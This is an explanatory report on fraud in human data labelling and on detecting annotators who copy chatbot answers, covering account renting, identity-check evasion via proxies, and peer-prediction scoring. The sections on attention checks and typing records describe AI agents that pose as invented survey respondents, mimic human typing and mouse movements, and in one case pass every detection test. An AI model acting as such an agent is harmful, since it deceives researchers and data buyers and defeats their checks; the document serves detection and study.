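Some workers buy an account outright, while others use one whose holder keeps control of it and splits the pay with them. The reporters posed as a Romanian account holder offering workers 40% of the earnings, and several people in Kenya replied. One said the offer was "not bad", although a Canadian account holder was giving him 50%. One seller advertised an account that pays $35 an hour, at which a 40% share would give the worker $14 an hour.

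A worker can get past an identity check by using an account opened with someone else's real identity. In another test, a man with a Kenyan phone number tried to open an Outlier account using a reporter's Spanish phone number and personal details. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another place. The reporters stopped when Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for photo identification. A willing account holder could have uploaded a genuine document and handed over the account.

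The investigation shows that the trade exists, but not what share of labels comes from it. Some adverts are scams. One seller took $100 from the reporters, demanded another $50 and never delivered an account. Platforms also catch some users. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for fraud. It did not directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work.

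The labels may still be good. One worker in Kenya said that he was experienced in mathematics and chemistry, and that poor work was what got accounts suspended. If he can solve a chemistry problem, his answer is just as good when he submits it through a Canadian account. But if a buyer wants to know which answer Canadians prefer, his opinion is the wrong data, even if it is careful and honest.

Shared accounts can also undermine checks that rely on several annotators. A buyer who orders three labels per item assumes that three people made them. If one person controls all three accounts, the buyer gets only one person's opinion, and the perfect agreement makes the label look unusually reliable.

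### Careless and hostile answers

Some human labels contain no useful judgement. A contractor who had trained models for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention, or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

That depends on how many people label each item. Suppose careful annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If a saboteur always picks the answer that seems worse, their label is right only 20% of the time. With three labels per item, the majority is right this often:

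| Annotators | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Three careful | 90% |
| Two careful, one random | 80% |
| Two careful, one hostile | 70% |

On a project with hundreds of annotators, one saboteur barely affects the average error rate. On the items that person labels, however, their vote raises the error rate from about 10% to 30%. If the buyer orders only one label per item, nobody can outvote the saboteur, and four in five of the saboteur's labels are wrong. A group of annotators with the same grievance would do much more damage, as would one person using several accounts.

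Blocking model answers can also leave a buyer with poor human answers instead. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in their Mechanical Turk survey, data quality fell. Some participants who would otherwise have pasted a reasonable answer may have typed a careless one.

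## Checking who did the work and how

The company that ordered medical preference pairs from doctors in Spain wants to verify that one of those doctors made each choice, without help. No single check establishes both, and most checks intrude on honest annotators' privacy or could lead to false accusations against them.

### Identity and skills

The company can begin by comparing each applicant's photo ID with a live picture and looking up their medical registration. This shows that a real doctor opened the account, but not who uses it afterwards. Repeating the live picture check at unpredictable times makes it harder to rent the account out.

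Location checks compare the annotator's internet address with the country on the account. They catch careless account buyers but miss anyone using a residential proxy, and they can wrongly flag a doctor who is travelling or using a VPN. Identity and location still matter because some apparent bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman reports that seemingly automated survey answers came from people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money.

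Doctors who take a skills test at home can use a chatbot, so the test doesn't show what they can do without one. A short video call in which the doctor explains a few choices aloud is better evidence of their own skill, but interviewing 100 doctors for 15 minutes each would take 25 hours.

Identity checks also create a store of passport and face images that a thief could use to open accounts in the doctors' names. The vendor can reduce this risk by keeping those files itself and giving the buyer only a code for each doctor.

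### Instructions, pay and blocked pasting

Annotators can obey a ban on models only if they know what it covers. A doctor might assume that it allows a translation tool or a drug database. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) note in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that some people use models innocently, for instance to translate instructions. The company should therefore list the permitted tools and let annotators report using any others without losing pay.

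Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested how much asking workers not to use language models, or making it technically harder, reduces their use. The team included two employees of Prolific, where it recruited the workers. In the first study, 161 workers (the figure given in the 2025 journal version) summarized medical abstracts with no instruction about models. Using a classifier, the team estimated that models had written about a third of the summaries.

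Later that month, the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw no request about models. Others saw an indirect request to summarize "in your own words", or a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning about monitoring. The abstract appeared as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting. The classifier estimated model use as follows:

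| | Ordinary text | Image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

On average across the table, the direct request lowered model use by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and blocked pasting by 7. The indirect request lowered it by only 2, which could be due to chance. Each cell has about 80 people, so small differences between cells mean little. Even under the strictest versions, models wrote an estimated 16% of summaries.

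The direct request seems to have reduced how often workers admitted using ChatGPT more than how often they used it. With ordinary text, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of the share who used it fell by less than 4 points. Across all nine versions, 31 workers either finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using it.

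The ban also slightly reduced the quality of the summaries. In the journal version, the direct request reduced the share of important keywords kept in summaries by 5.8%, possibly because workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. Summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept more keywords than the others (40% compared with 31%) but were also more alike. A buyer who only wants informative summaries may therefore get worse ones by banning models, but a researcher studying how people summarize needs the ban.

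Blocking pasting removes a useful clue. In the first study, the classifier flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others. The hurdles have also weakened since 2023, because models can now read images and browser assistants can read the screen. On a preference task, the annotator only has to click on an answer, so blocking pasting achieves nothing unless copying the two answers is blocked too. Blocking copying would also stop an honest doctor from copying a drug's name into a database.

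The experiment didn't vary pay. Paying annotators by the hour instead of by the item removes the reward for using a model to finish quickly. But a tight time limit brings that reward back, and an annotator can still use a model and bill for the full time.

### Test items and attention checks

Test items have known answers, and attention checks tell the annotator which answer to select. Both catch people who click without reading, but passing them is not good evidence that a human did the work, because a capable model will pass them too.

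In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) demonstrated this with an AI agent that uses a language model to complete online surveys by itself. The agent extracts the questions from each page and passes them to the model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The model answers as an invented person with a given age, education, income and home state, and uses its earlier answers to stay consistent. The agent then enters the answers with realistic reading times and mouse movements, and types any text one key at a time, including typos.

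Westwood had an AI agent pose as 300 invented people and gave each of them 20 attention checks. The agent failed 10 of the 6,000 checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that few people could do, such as writing a program in FORTRAN. Completing a survey with the agent cost about $0.05, and Westwood puts the pay for a standard survey at $1.50.

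To save time, Westwood generated these answers without running the part of the agent that imitates typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% result shows that attention checks can't stop such an agent, but not that it would escape detection if its typing and mouse movements were recorded. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks its users over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of them works for Prolific. Their objection is reasonable for surveys, but it is less reassuring for a labelling company, because a verified doctor could hand an established account to an agent.

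Some newer test items use differences between people and models to check who did the work. One kind hides an instruction in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person doesn't see. It won't catch a doctor who gives a model a photo of the screen, because the hidden text doesn't show up in the photo. It could also wrongly flag a blind annotator whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud. Another kind asks for something a model can do and most people can't. This is a poor test for experts who may know the answer.

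### Timing, typing and screen records

Prolific has added two automatic checks based on behaviour, according to *Authenticity checks*, an article by a Prolific researcher (Gordon, 2026). The first, launched in May 2025, looks for more than 15 signs that a person is using a model for written answers, such as pasting and switching browser tabs. The second, added in February 2026, looks for AI agents on any type of question.

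Prolific tested the second check on 125 people and on five agents that each took the survey 25 times. It flagged every agent run without flagging any people. Mouse tracking caught 94% of the agent runs and wrongly flagged 4% of the people, while ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agent runs. But the people were all among Prolific's most highly rated participants, and a check that makes no mistakes on 125 people could still wrongly flag 2% of a larger group. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

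*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several kinds of agent and to participants on seven platforms. More than 16% of the people tested in person failed some of the tests. Without that group, the researchers could have mistaken similar failures online for evidence of AI agents.

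The best single test used a record of typing. It flagged text entered unusually fast or evenly, with too few keystrokes, or by pasting that autocomplete couldn't explain. All 211 people passed, and every commercial agent working alone failed. When a person helped the agent Atlas, the test caught only 63% of attempts.

Using the five best tests together, the researchers flagged 2.4% of the people they had met in person, 6.0% of Prolific participants and 41.0% of those on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific and in-person rates did not differ significantly. A separate study that Prolific funded, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also found that agents were rare outside Mechanical Turk, and concluded that variation in the quality of human answers was the larger problem.

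Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests. The finished agent passed every test it tried to evade, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Cheating on a survey that pays so little is unprofitable, but an expert who bills $150 an hour would earn about $56 in that time, so cost is much weaker protection for a labelling project. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would help, because every agent built without knowledge of them failed.

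These tests mainly detect agents. A doctor who reads a chatbot's choice on a phone and then selects it by hand leaves an ordinary record of human behaviour. The company can ask for a short written reason to get some typing to examine, but the doctor can also copy the reason from the phone by hand.

Response times are good evidence of carelessness, since nobody can compare two long medical answers in four seconds. They are weaker evidence of model use. In the second study by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers who admitted using a model finished 22% sooner on average, but the difference was not significant where the page had a hurdle to using one. Another group of researchers had suggested that response times revealed bots in their Prolific data, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* they accept a critic's demonstration that the patterns were not enough to show that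 bots were present. Strict speed limits can also penalize experienced annotators, and typing rules can penalize people who dictate because of a disability.

Screenshots or recordings can show a chatbot open on the annotator's computer, but not one on a second device. Software that takes over the whole screen can't detect a second device either, and Westwood considers it impractical for surveys because many people take them on phones. Monitoring is also the most intrusive remote check. On a doctor's own computer, it could capture private messages or a patient's records. A company that insists on it should at least supply a separate computer for the work and delete the images after review.

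### Text detectors and false accusations

A text detector estimates whether a model wrote a passage, so it can't check a label that is only a click. Even when it correctly identifies model-written text, a person may have made the judgement that the text explains. For example, a detector may flag the English translation of a Spanish doctor's explanation because a model translated it, even if the doctor chose the answer unaided.

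Velutharambath and colleagues report that existing detectors become much less accurate when someone has paraphrased the text or when it differs from the detector's training data. Passages written jointly by a person and a model are even harder to classify. Of the 44 researchers in their survey who had seen model use, only five ran a detector. Most relied on unusually fast work or on writing style, which is a subjective clue.

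Even a fairly accurate detector can accuse many innocent people when most annotators are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators use a model, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 80 users and 45 of the 900 honest annotators, so 45 of the 125 people flagged are innocent. In general,

innocent share of those flagged = f(1 − p) / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of annotators who use a model, s is the share of users the detector catches and f is the share of honest annotators it wrongly flags. The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

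| Users among 1,000 annotators | Users flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 35 | 13% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

A vendor's claimed precision, the share of flagged people who used a model, applies only to groups where a similar share of people used one. Gordon reports a precision of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.6% for Prolific's first check. If a check with that false-positive rate caught 80% of model users, and only 20 in 1,000 annotators used a model, about 27% of the people it flagged would not have used one.

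Repeating a check makes false accusations more likely. If a detector has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest annotator each week, and its mistakes are independent, that person has a 64% chance of at least one false flag in 20 weeks.

Requiring a second piece of evidence greatly reduces the problem. An independent check of the 125 flagged people, with the same error rates, would again flag 64 users and about two innocent people. But a second text detector is unlikely to be independent, since a doctor's formal English could mislead both detectors. The company would do better to ask flagged annotators to label a few new items on a video call and explain their choices.

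The company can also decide what to do with the labels separately from what to do about the annotator. Setting aside all the work from the 125 flagged people would reduce the share of annotators using a model from 10% to 2.3%, but it would also remove some good labels. Setting work aside needs less proof than dismissing someone or refusing to pay. Among the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 rejected suspect submissions, 17 blocked workers and 7 withheld payment. A person facing any of these should be able to see the evidence and reply, which is difficult when reviewers have to keep their reasons secret, as on OpenAI's projects.

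### Supervised work on site

If doctors work in a room with a supervisor, on computers that can open only the labelling software and approved references, the company can see who makes each choice and what tools they use. The supervisor can also ask about anything suspicious right away, before it leads to an accusation. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions, even by video, the strongest form of verification, but warn that they require far more staff.

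If one supervisor earning $30 an hour watches ten annotators, supervision adds $3 to the cost of each hour of labelling. That is 2% for doctors paid $150 an hour and 20% for crowd workers paid $15, before rent and travel. Finding enough people nearby may be harder than covering the cost, and those who can attend may differ from those who can't. Supervised annotators can also still be careless or lack the knowledge they need.

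Few projects could collect 100,000 pairs this way, but many could collect a small reference set. If three doctors each label 500 pairs at three minutes a pair, the work takes 75 hours in total. The company can then compare the remote labels with this set, whose origin it knows.

### A record for every label

The results of these checks are useful later only if the company can connect them to particular labels. For one preference pair, the record might look like this:

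| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | Annotator D-17, a cardiologist registered in Spain; identity last checked on 3 November 2026 |
| When | 9 November 2026, 10:42 to 10:47 |
| Tools | Labelling software version 5.1; no model suggestion on screen; drug database permitted; no other tools reported |
| Instructions | Version 3, which puts a safe dose ahead of a friendly tone |
| Original label | Answer B is slightly better |
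| Later changes | On 12 November, reviewer R-04 changed the label to answer A because B gave the wrong dose |

If the vendor dismisses annotator D-17 in December, the company can find every label from that account and have someone else redo a sample. If version 3 of the instructions turns out to contain a mistake, the company can find the labels made under that version. Keeping the original labels also lets the company check whether reviewers are correcting errors or removing minority opinions.

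The record for a model-generated label should include the model's exact version, the prompt and any settings, such as the level of randomness. If a person saw a model's suggestion before choosing a label, the record should include both the suggestion and the final choice. When a filter removes an item, the company should record the reason and the filter's version.

The vendor can store the doctor's name separately from the labels and delete raw typing records once the period for disputes has ended. It should also give the buyer information about the workforce as a whole. Westwood recommends that survey researchers ask how often a platform rechecks identities, how much work it lets one person do, whether anyone has reported a participant for using AI, and whether participants' locations match their accounts. Buyers can ask a labelling vendor the same questions. None of this proves that D-17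 worked unaided, since "no other tools reported" relies on the doctor's own account.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some developers to document parts of this process. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage their training, validation and test data responsibly. This covers the data's origin and steps such as annotation, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

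Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, a provider may use a model to label or generate data, but the same duties apply as for human labels, including examining the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers may exceptionally process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct such biases. That exception is too narrow to justify routinely adding annotators' religion or ethnicity to every label record.

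These rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (8 July 2026) amended the AI Act. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help providers show compliance are still in development.

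General-purpose models, including large language models, have been subject to a separate set of EU rules since 2 August 2025. Anyone who has put a new one on the EU market since then must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's template for the summary has a section on synthetic data, where developers give information about the models that generated it. Enforcement, including fines, began on 2 August 2026. The summary describes training data only in broad categories, so readers can't use it to trace a particular label. Developers also can't disclose model answers that annotators passed off as their own if they never detected them.

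## Detecting copied model answers from the labels alone

A doctor who copies answer A from a chatbot submits the same label as one who chose A independently. A text detector can't analyse a single letter, and test items don't catch someone copying from a capable model, because the model passes them too. A buyer can still compare each annotator's answers with other people's answers to the same questions. This requires at least two labels per question and many questions per annotator.

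### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced what is now the standard way to judge annotators when nobody knows the right answers. They wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their method gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person chooses each answer for each true label. For example, one annotator might label 90% of toxic comments as toxic, but also 5% of safe ones.

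Neither the true labels nor the matrices are known at the start, so the method estimates each from the other. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label video clips for boredom, confusion and similar states, gives the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely label for each item from the annotators' answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and count each annotator's errors.
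3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In step 3, each possible label c gets a score:

score(c) = log π(c) + Σ log P(annotator's answer | true label is c)

Here π(c) is the share of items with label c, and the sum covers everyone who labelled the item. The item gets the label with the highest score. If two labels are equally common, the vote of an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. The vote of one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.4, so it takes six such annotators to outvote the first.

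Adding the terms this way assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally common. Two work honestly and are right 80% of the time. The other three paste in answers from the same model, which is right 75% of the time.

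The three copiers always agree, so they win every majority vote in step 1 and appear to make no errors in step 2. The honest annotators match the model only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of questions, so their estimated accuracy is 65%. Step 3 then gives the copiers all the weight, and nothing changes after that. The method rates the three copiers as perfect and the two honest annotators as poor, although the honest annotators are more accurate.

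Copied answers can lead to wrong labels even when the method uses the correct error rate for each person. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give an example with three annotators where assuming independence produces the wrong label with near certainty, even with correct error rates. Their method models which annotators tend to vote together, and it did better than the standard methods on three real datasets labelled by model judges.

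Shared mistakes are an obvious sign of copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that look for them, but notes that these methods stop working when people copy from an accurate source, because there are few mistakes to share. Annotators who always agree may be copying, or they may all be right. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) says that collusion is impossible to detect without ground-truth labels. The buyer needs some information from outside the group, but it doesn't have to be ground-truth labels. If the buyer suspects that annotators are copying a model, the model's answers may be enough.

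### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores annotators by how informative their answers are about one another's, so it doesn't require the right answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 as a way to set pay. Their method rewards an annotator whose answer helps to predict a randomly chosen peer's. An annotator earns the most by answering honestly, provided everyone else does too.

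The original version has two practical weaknesses. The buyer must know beforehand how people's answers are related (*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025), and annotators may earn just as much if they all give uninformative answers (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, address both by using many questions. Their correlated agreement method rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same question and penalises them for agreeing across different questions:

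score = agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

Suppose 5% of comments are toxic and two lazy annotators label every comment safe. Their labels always match, whether we compare them on the same comment or on different comments, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful annotators might agree that 4% of comments are toxic and 94% are safe, and disagree on the remaining 2%. Their labels match 98% of the time on the same comment and 90.5% of the time on different comments, so they score 0.98 − 0.905 = 0.075. The careful pair ranks higher on this score, while the lazy pair would rank higher on plain agreement.

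Shnayder and colleagues prove that under the correlated agreement method, no set of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honest answers, and that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking at the question. But the proof doesn't account for chatbots, which let people give informative answers without any effort of their own. Copied answers vary from question to question just as honest ones do, and copiers agree with one another more often than honest people do. The method can therefore rank copiers first.

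This problem can also arise without copying. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models. It measures how one model's answer changes the probability that a second model gives to a third model's answer. Models that share the same mistakes could score well on this test.

### Taking out what the model already knows

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt correlated agreement to deal with copied model answers. The buyer first has a model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. The score still rewards agreement on the same question, but the penalty is now based on agreement across different questions from the same group.

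Two honest annotators might both say yes on 60% of the questions that the model answers "yes", both say no on 20% and split on the other 20%. They agree on 80% of shared questions. Each says yes 70% of the time, so across different questions they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

Two annotators who copy the model answer yes to every question in this group. Their answers match whether we compare them on the same question or on different questions, so they score 0.

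| Pair of annotators | Agree on the same question | Agree across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Both copy the model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one copier | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Without grouping, the copiers would score higher than the honest pair. Suppose the model answers "no" to the other half of the questions, and the honest annotators' answers there are the same as those above with "yes" and "no" swapped. Ungrouped, agreement across questions is 50% for both pairs, so the copiers would score 0.50 and the honest pair 0.30.

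The table's last row shows that an annotator's score also depends on their peers. An honest annotator paired only with copiers scores 0. If half of an honest annotator's peers copy, the average score is 0.11, and it falls further as more of them copy.

Scores are also noisy. With one comparison per question, the score of an honest annotator whose true score is 0.22 will typically be off by about 0.07 after 73 questions and about 0.05 after 180.

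When there are more than two possible answers, the buyer first has to work out which pairs count as agreement. In each group, two answers count as agreement if they appear together on the same question more often than they would by chance. For example, "A is slightly better" and "A is clearly better" might count as agreement on a five-point preference scale. The final score is the average over the groups, weighted by how common each model answer is.

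### What the theory guarantees

By the main theorem, no form of cheating can raise an annotator's expected score more than slightly above that of honest work if two conditions hold. First, an annotator's copied answer must add almost no information about the truth beyond the answer from the buyer's own model. Second, two annotators' copied answers must be almost independent given the truth and the buyer's model's answer.

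The margin is small only if these conditions hold very closely. It is

margin = (ε + εᵢ + εⱼ) × L² + (εᵢ + εⱼ) × L³

where L is the number of possible answers and the three ε terms measure how far the conditions fail. If each is 0.01, the margin is 0.28 for yes-or-no questions and 3.25 for a five-point scale. No score can exceed 1, so in the second case the theorem guarantees nothing. Such worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic, but this one is little comfort to someone buying preference labels on a five-point scale.

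A second result requires much weaker assumptions but covers only simple cheating, where an annotator answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. In that case, honest work earns the most as long as two honest annotators' answers share more information, beyond what the buyer's model answers contain, than the answers of two copiers or of a copier and an honest annotator.

Both results also assume that people's answers are correlated with the model's only because both depend on the truth. That may not hold for preferences, because annotators and a chatbot can both favour a confident but wrong answer.

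### Results with simulated cheaters

Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the annotators in two existing datasets with simulated cheaters, because real datasets don't record who cheated. The first contains 3,459 comments posted under political news in August 2021. For each comment, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether it was hateful, offensive or toxic, and each worker labelled 73 comments on average. The second, collected by Miranda and colleagues, contains 10,461 comparisons of two chatbot answers. Two ordinary annotators and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, rated each pair on a five-point scale, and each person rated about 180 pairs.

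The simulated cheaters either copied a model's answers, guessed at random in proportion to how common each answer was, or gave the most common answer 90% of the time. Each kind made up between 0% and 20% of the annotators. The copiers and the buyer used the same model but ran it separately, so their answers could differ.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen honest annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, cheaters tend to outrank honest people. With GPT-4 as the copied model, the average results were:

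| Labels | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A fifth method, which counts agreement only on answers that differ from the buyer's model answer, matched correlated agreement on preferences at 0.70. The conditioned method was steadier as the mixture of cheaters changed. Its tenth-percentile AUC across the preference trials was 0.77, while no other method's was above 0.45.

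The large advantage on preferences depended on GPT-4. When the copiers used one of the other four models, the method of Dawid and Skene did at least as well:

| Model the copiers used | Dawid and Skene | Conditioned method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The weaker models probably disagreed with people often enough for their copiers to stand out as poor annotators. On the comments, the conditioned method still outperformed Dawid and Skene with all five models. Most people who copy today would use a far stronger model than any of these, so the GPT-4 result is probably the most relevant.

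Even at an AUC of 0.85, the scores of honest annotators and cheaters overlap a lot. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of honest annotators would catch about 43% of cheaters. Among 1,000 annotators, 100 of them cheaters, it would flag 43 cheaters and 45 honest people. At an AUC of 0.70, a cut-off that flagged the same 45 honest people would catch only 18 cheaters.

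These results may understate the method's accuracy because the researchers treated every original annotator as honest. Some may have been careless or copied from a model, and a correct low score for one of them would count as a mistake. But the simulation made copying unusually easy to detect, since every copier used the buyer's model on every question.

The buyer doesn't need a model answer to every question. When 15% of annotators copied, model answers to half the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one combination of dataset and model. But a model could answer all 10,461 comparisons for about $100, at less than a cent per answer, so the buyer has little reason to collect fewer.

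### When copiers ask the same model or a different one

Even if the buyer has the right model, two copiers' answers can still be related, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that in the "yes" group, the model always answers yes to 80% of the questions and is equally likely to answer yes or no to the rest. Two copiers who ask it separately agree 90% of the time on the same question and 82% of the time on different questions, so they score the difference, 0.08, instead of 0.

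Zhang, Pang and colleagues found such leftover relationships in all their datasets, so the main theorem's conditions don't hold in practice. The weaker condition, that people share more with one another than copiers do, held for all five models on the comments but failed for GPT-4 on preferences. There, two sets of GPT-4 answers shared 0.256 beyond what the buyer's GPT-4 answers explained, compared with 0.225 for two people. These figures use the paper's measure, which is twice the score used here.

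The same combination produced the 0.85. The method probably still worked because at most 20% of annotators were copiers, so copiers mostly had honest peers. In a project where GPT-4 copiers often labelled the same items as one another, the method could have ranked them above the honest annotators.

Guessing the wrong model is a bigger problem for the buyer. Suppose all the copiers use another chatbot, which gives the same answer as the buyer's model 80% of the time. In the buyer's "yes" group, two copiers agree on every shared question, and their answers to different questions match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.32, which is well above the 0.22 for two honest people. The copiers would score lower than honest people only if the two models matched on more than about 87% of questions.

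Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest getting answers from every model that annotators are likely to use, scoring each annotator against each model and keeping the lowest score. A person who answers independently should score reasonably well with every model, while a copier should score badly with at least one. The approach worked best overall when copiers chose at random between two models and the buyer had both. The test didn't include a model that the buyer lacked.

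They also argue that copying matters less if every cheater uses a different model, because the copied answers will differ and look like outliers. More recent evidence casts doubt on this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label pairs of sentences, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, and it was almost as high for models from different developers as for models from the same one. The effective number of independent votes is

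k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. For the nine models, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Dawid and Skene's method couldn't recover the lost information. It was right on 70.7% of items in the main dataset, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

Annotators who use different chatbots could therefore still look like a reliable group. But this overlap doesn't mean the buyer can substitute one model for another when calculating scores. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were the most closely correlated of any pair (0.60), can't have chosen the same label on more than about 83% of items, given their error rates. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the models might match more often on ordinary items.

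### Annotators who mix their own views with the model's

Someone who copies on half the questions and answers the rest honestly gets about half the usual score, which would be 0.11 with honest peers in the earlier example. An honest annotator with less skill or harder questions could easily get the same score.

More elaborate mixing can defeat the method. For example, an annotator might work out their own answer to each question, look at the model's, and say yes if either answer is yes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that if copied answers remain related after grouping, a pair of annotators who do this can sometimes score higher than an honest pair. They consider such strategies unrealistic because they take more effort than honest work.

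A milder version is common, however. Annotators who see a model's suggestion often accept it unless they clearly disagree, and Schroeder and colleagues found that this pulled the whole set of labels towards the model's. Suppose two people review the model's "yes" answers. They both keep 80%, both change 15% to "no", and differ on the other 5%. Their answers match 95% of the time on the same question and 71% of the time across different questions, so their score is 0.24, slightly higher than the 0.22 for two people working unaided.

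The score is a reasonable measure of what people added, because these annotators agreed on which of the model's answers were wrong. But it doesn't show that they worked without help, so a buyer who needs unaided judgements can't rely on a high score. It might be enough for a buyer who only wants the model's mistakes corrected. Zhang, Pang and colleagues leave separating useful assistance from cheating to future work.

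### Models that answer more like people

The conditioned method measures what people share beyond the model's answers, so it has less to measure as models' answers become more like people's. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 models on labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers also labelled 100 texts per task, without discussing them.

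They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, alpha averaged 0.61 among them and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between a model and the researchers, excluding the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 among the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 between a model and the researchers. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts the researchers disagreed on. The researchers had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team might agree more.

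Human labels can still be useful when a model agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. Suppose two people and a model answer yes-or-no questions, every pair of the three agrees 80% of the time, and both answers are equally common. Where the model says yes, the two people both say yes on 70% of questions, both say no on 10% and split on 20%. They therefore agree on 80% of these questions, compared with the 68% expected if their answers were independent within this group. Their score is 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, so they share something that the model's answers don't capture.

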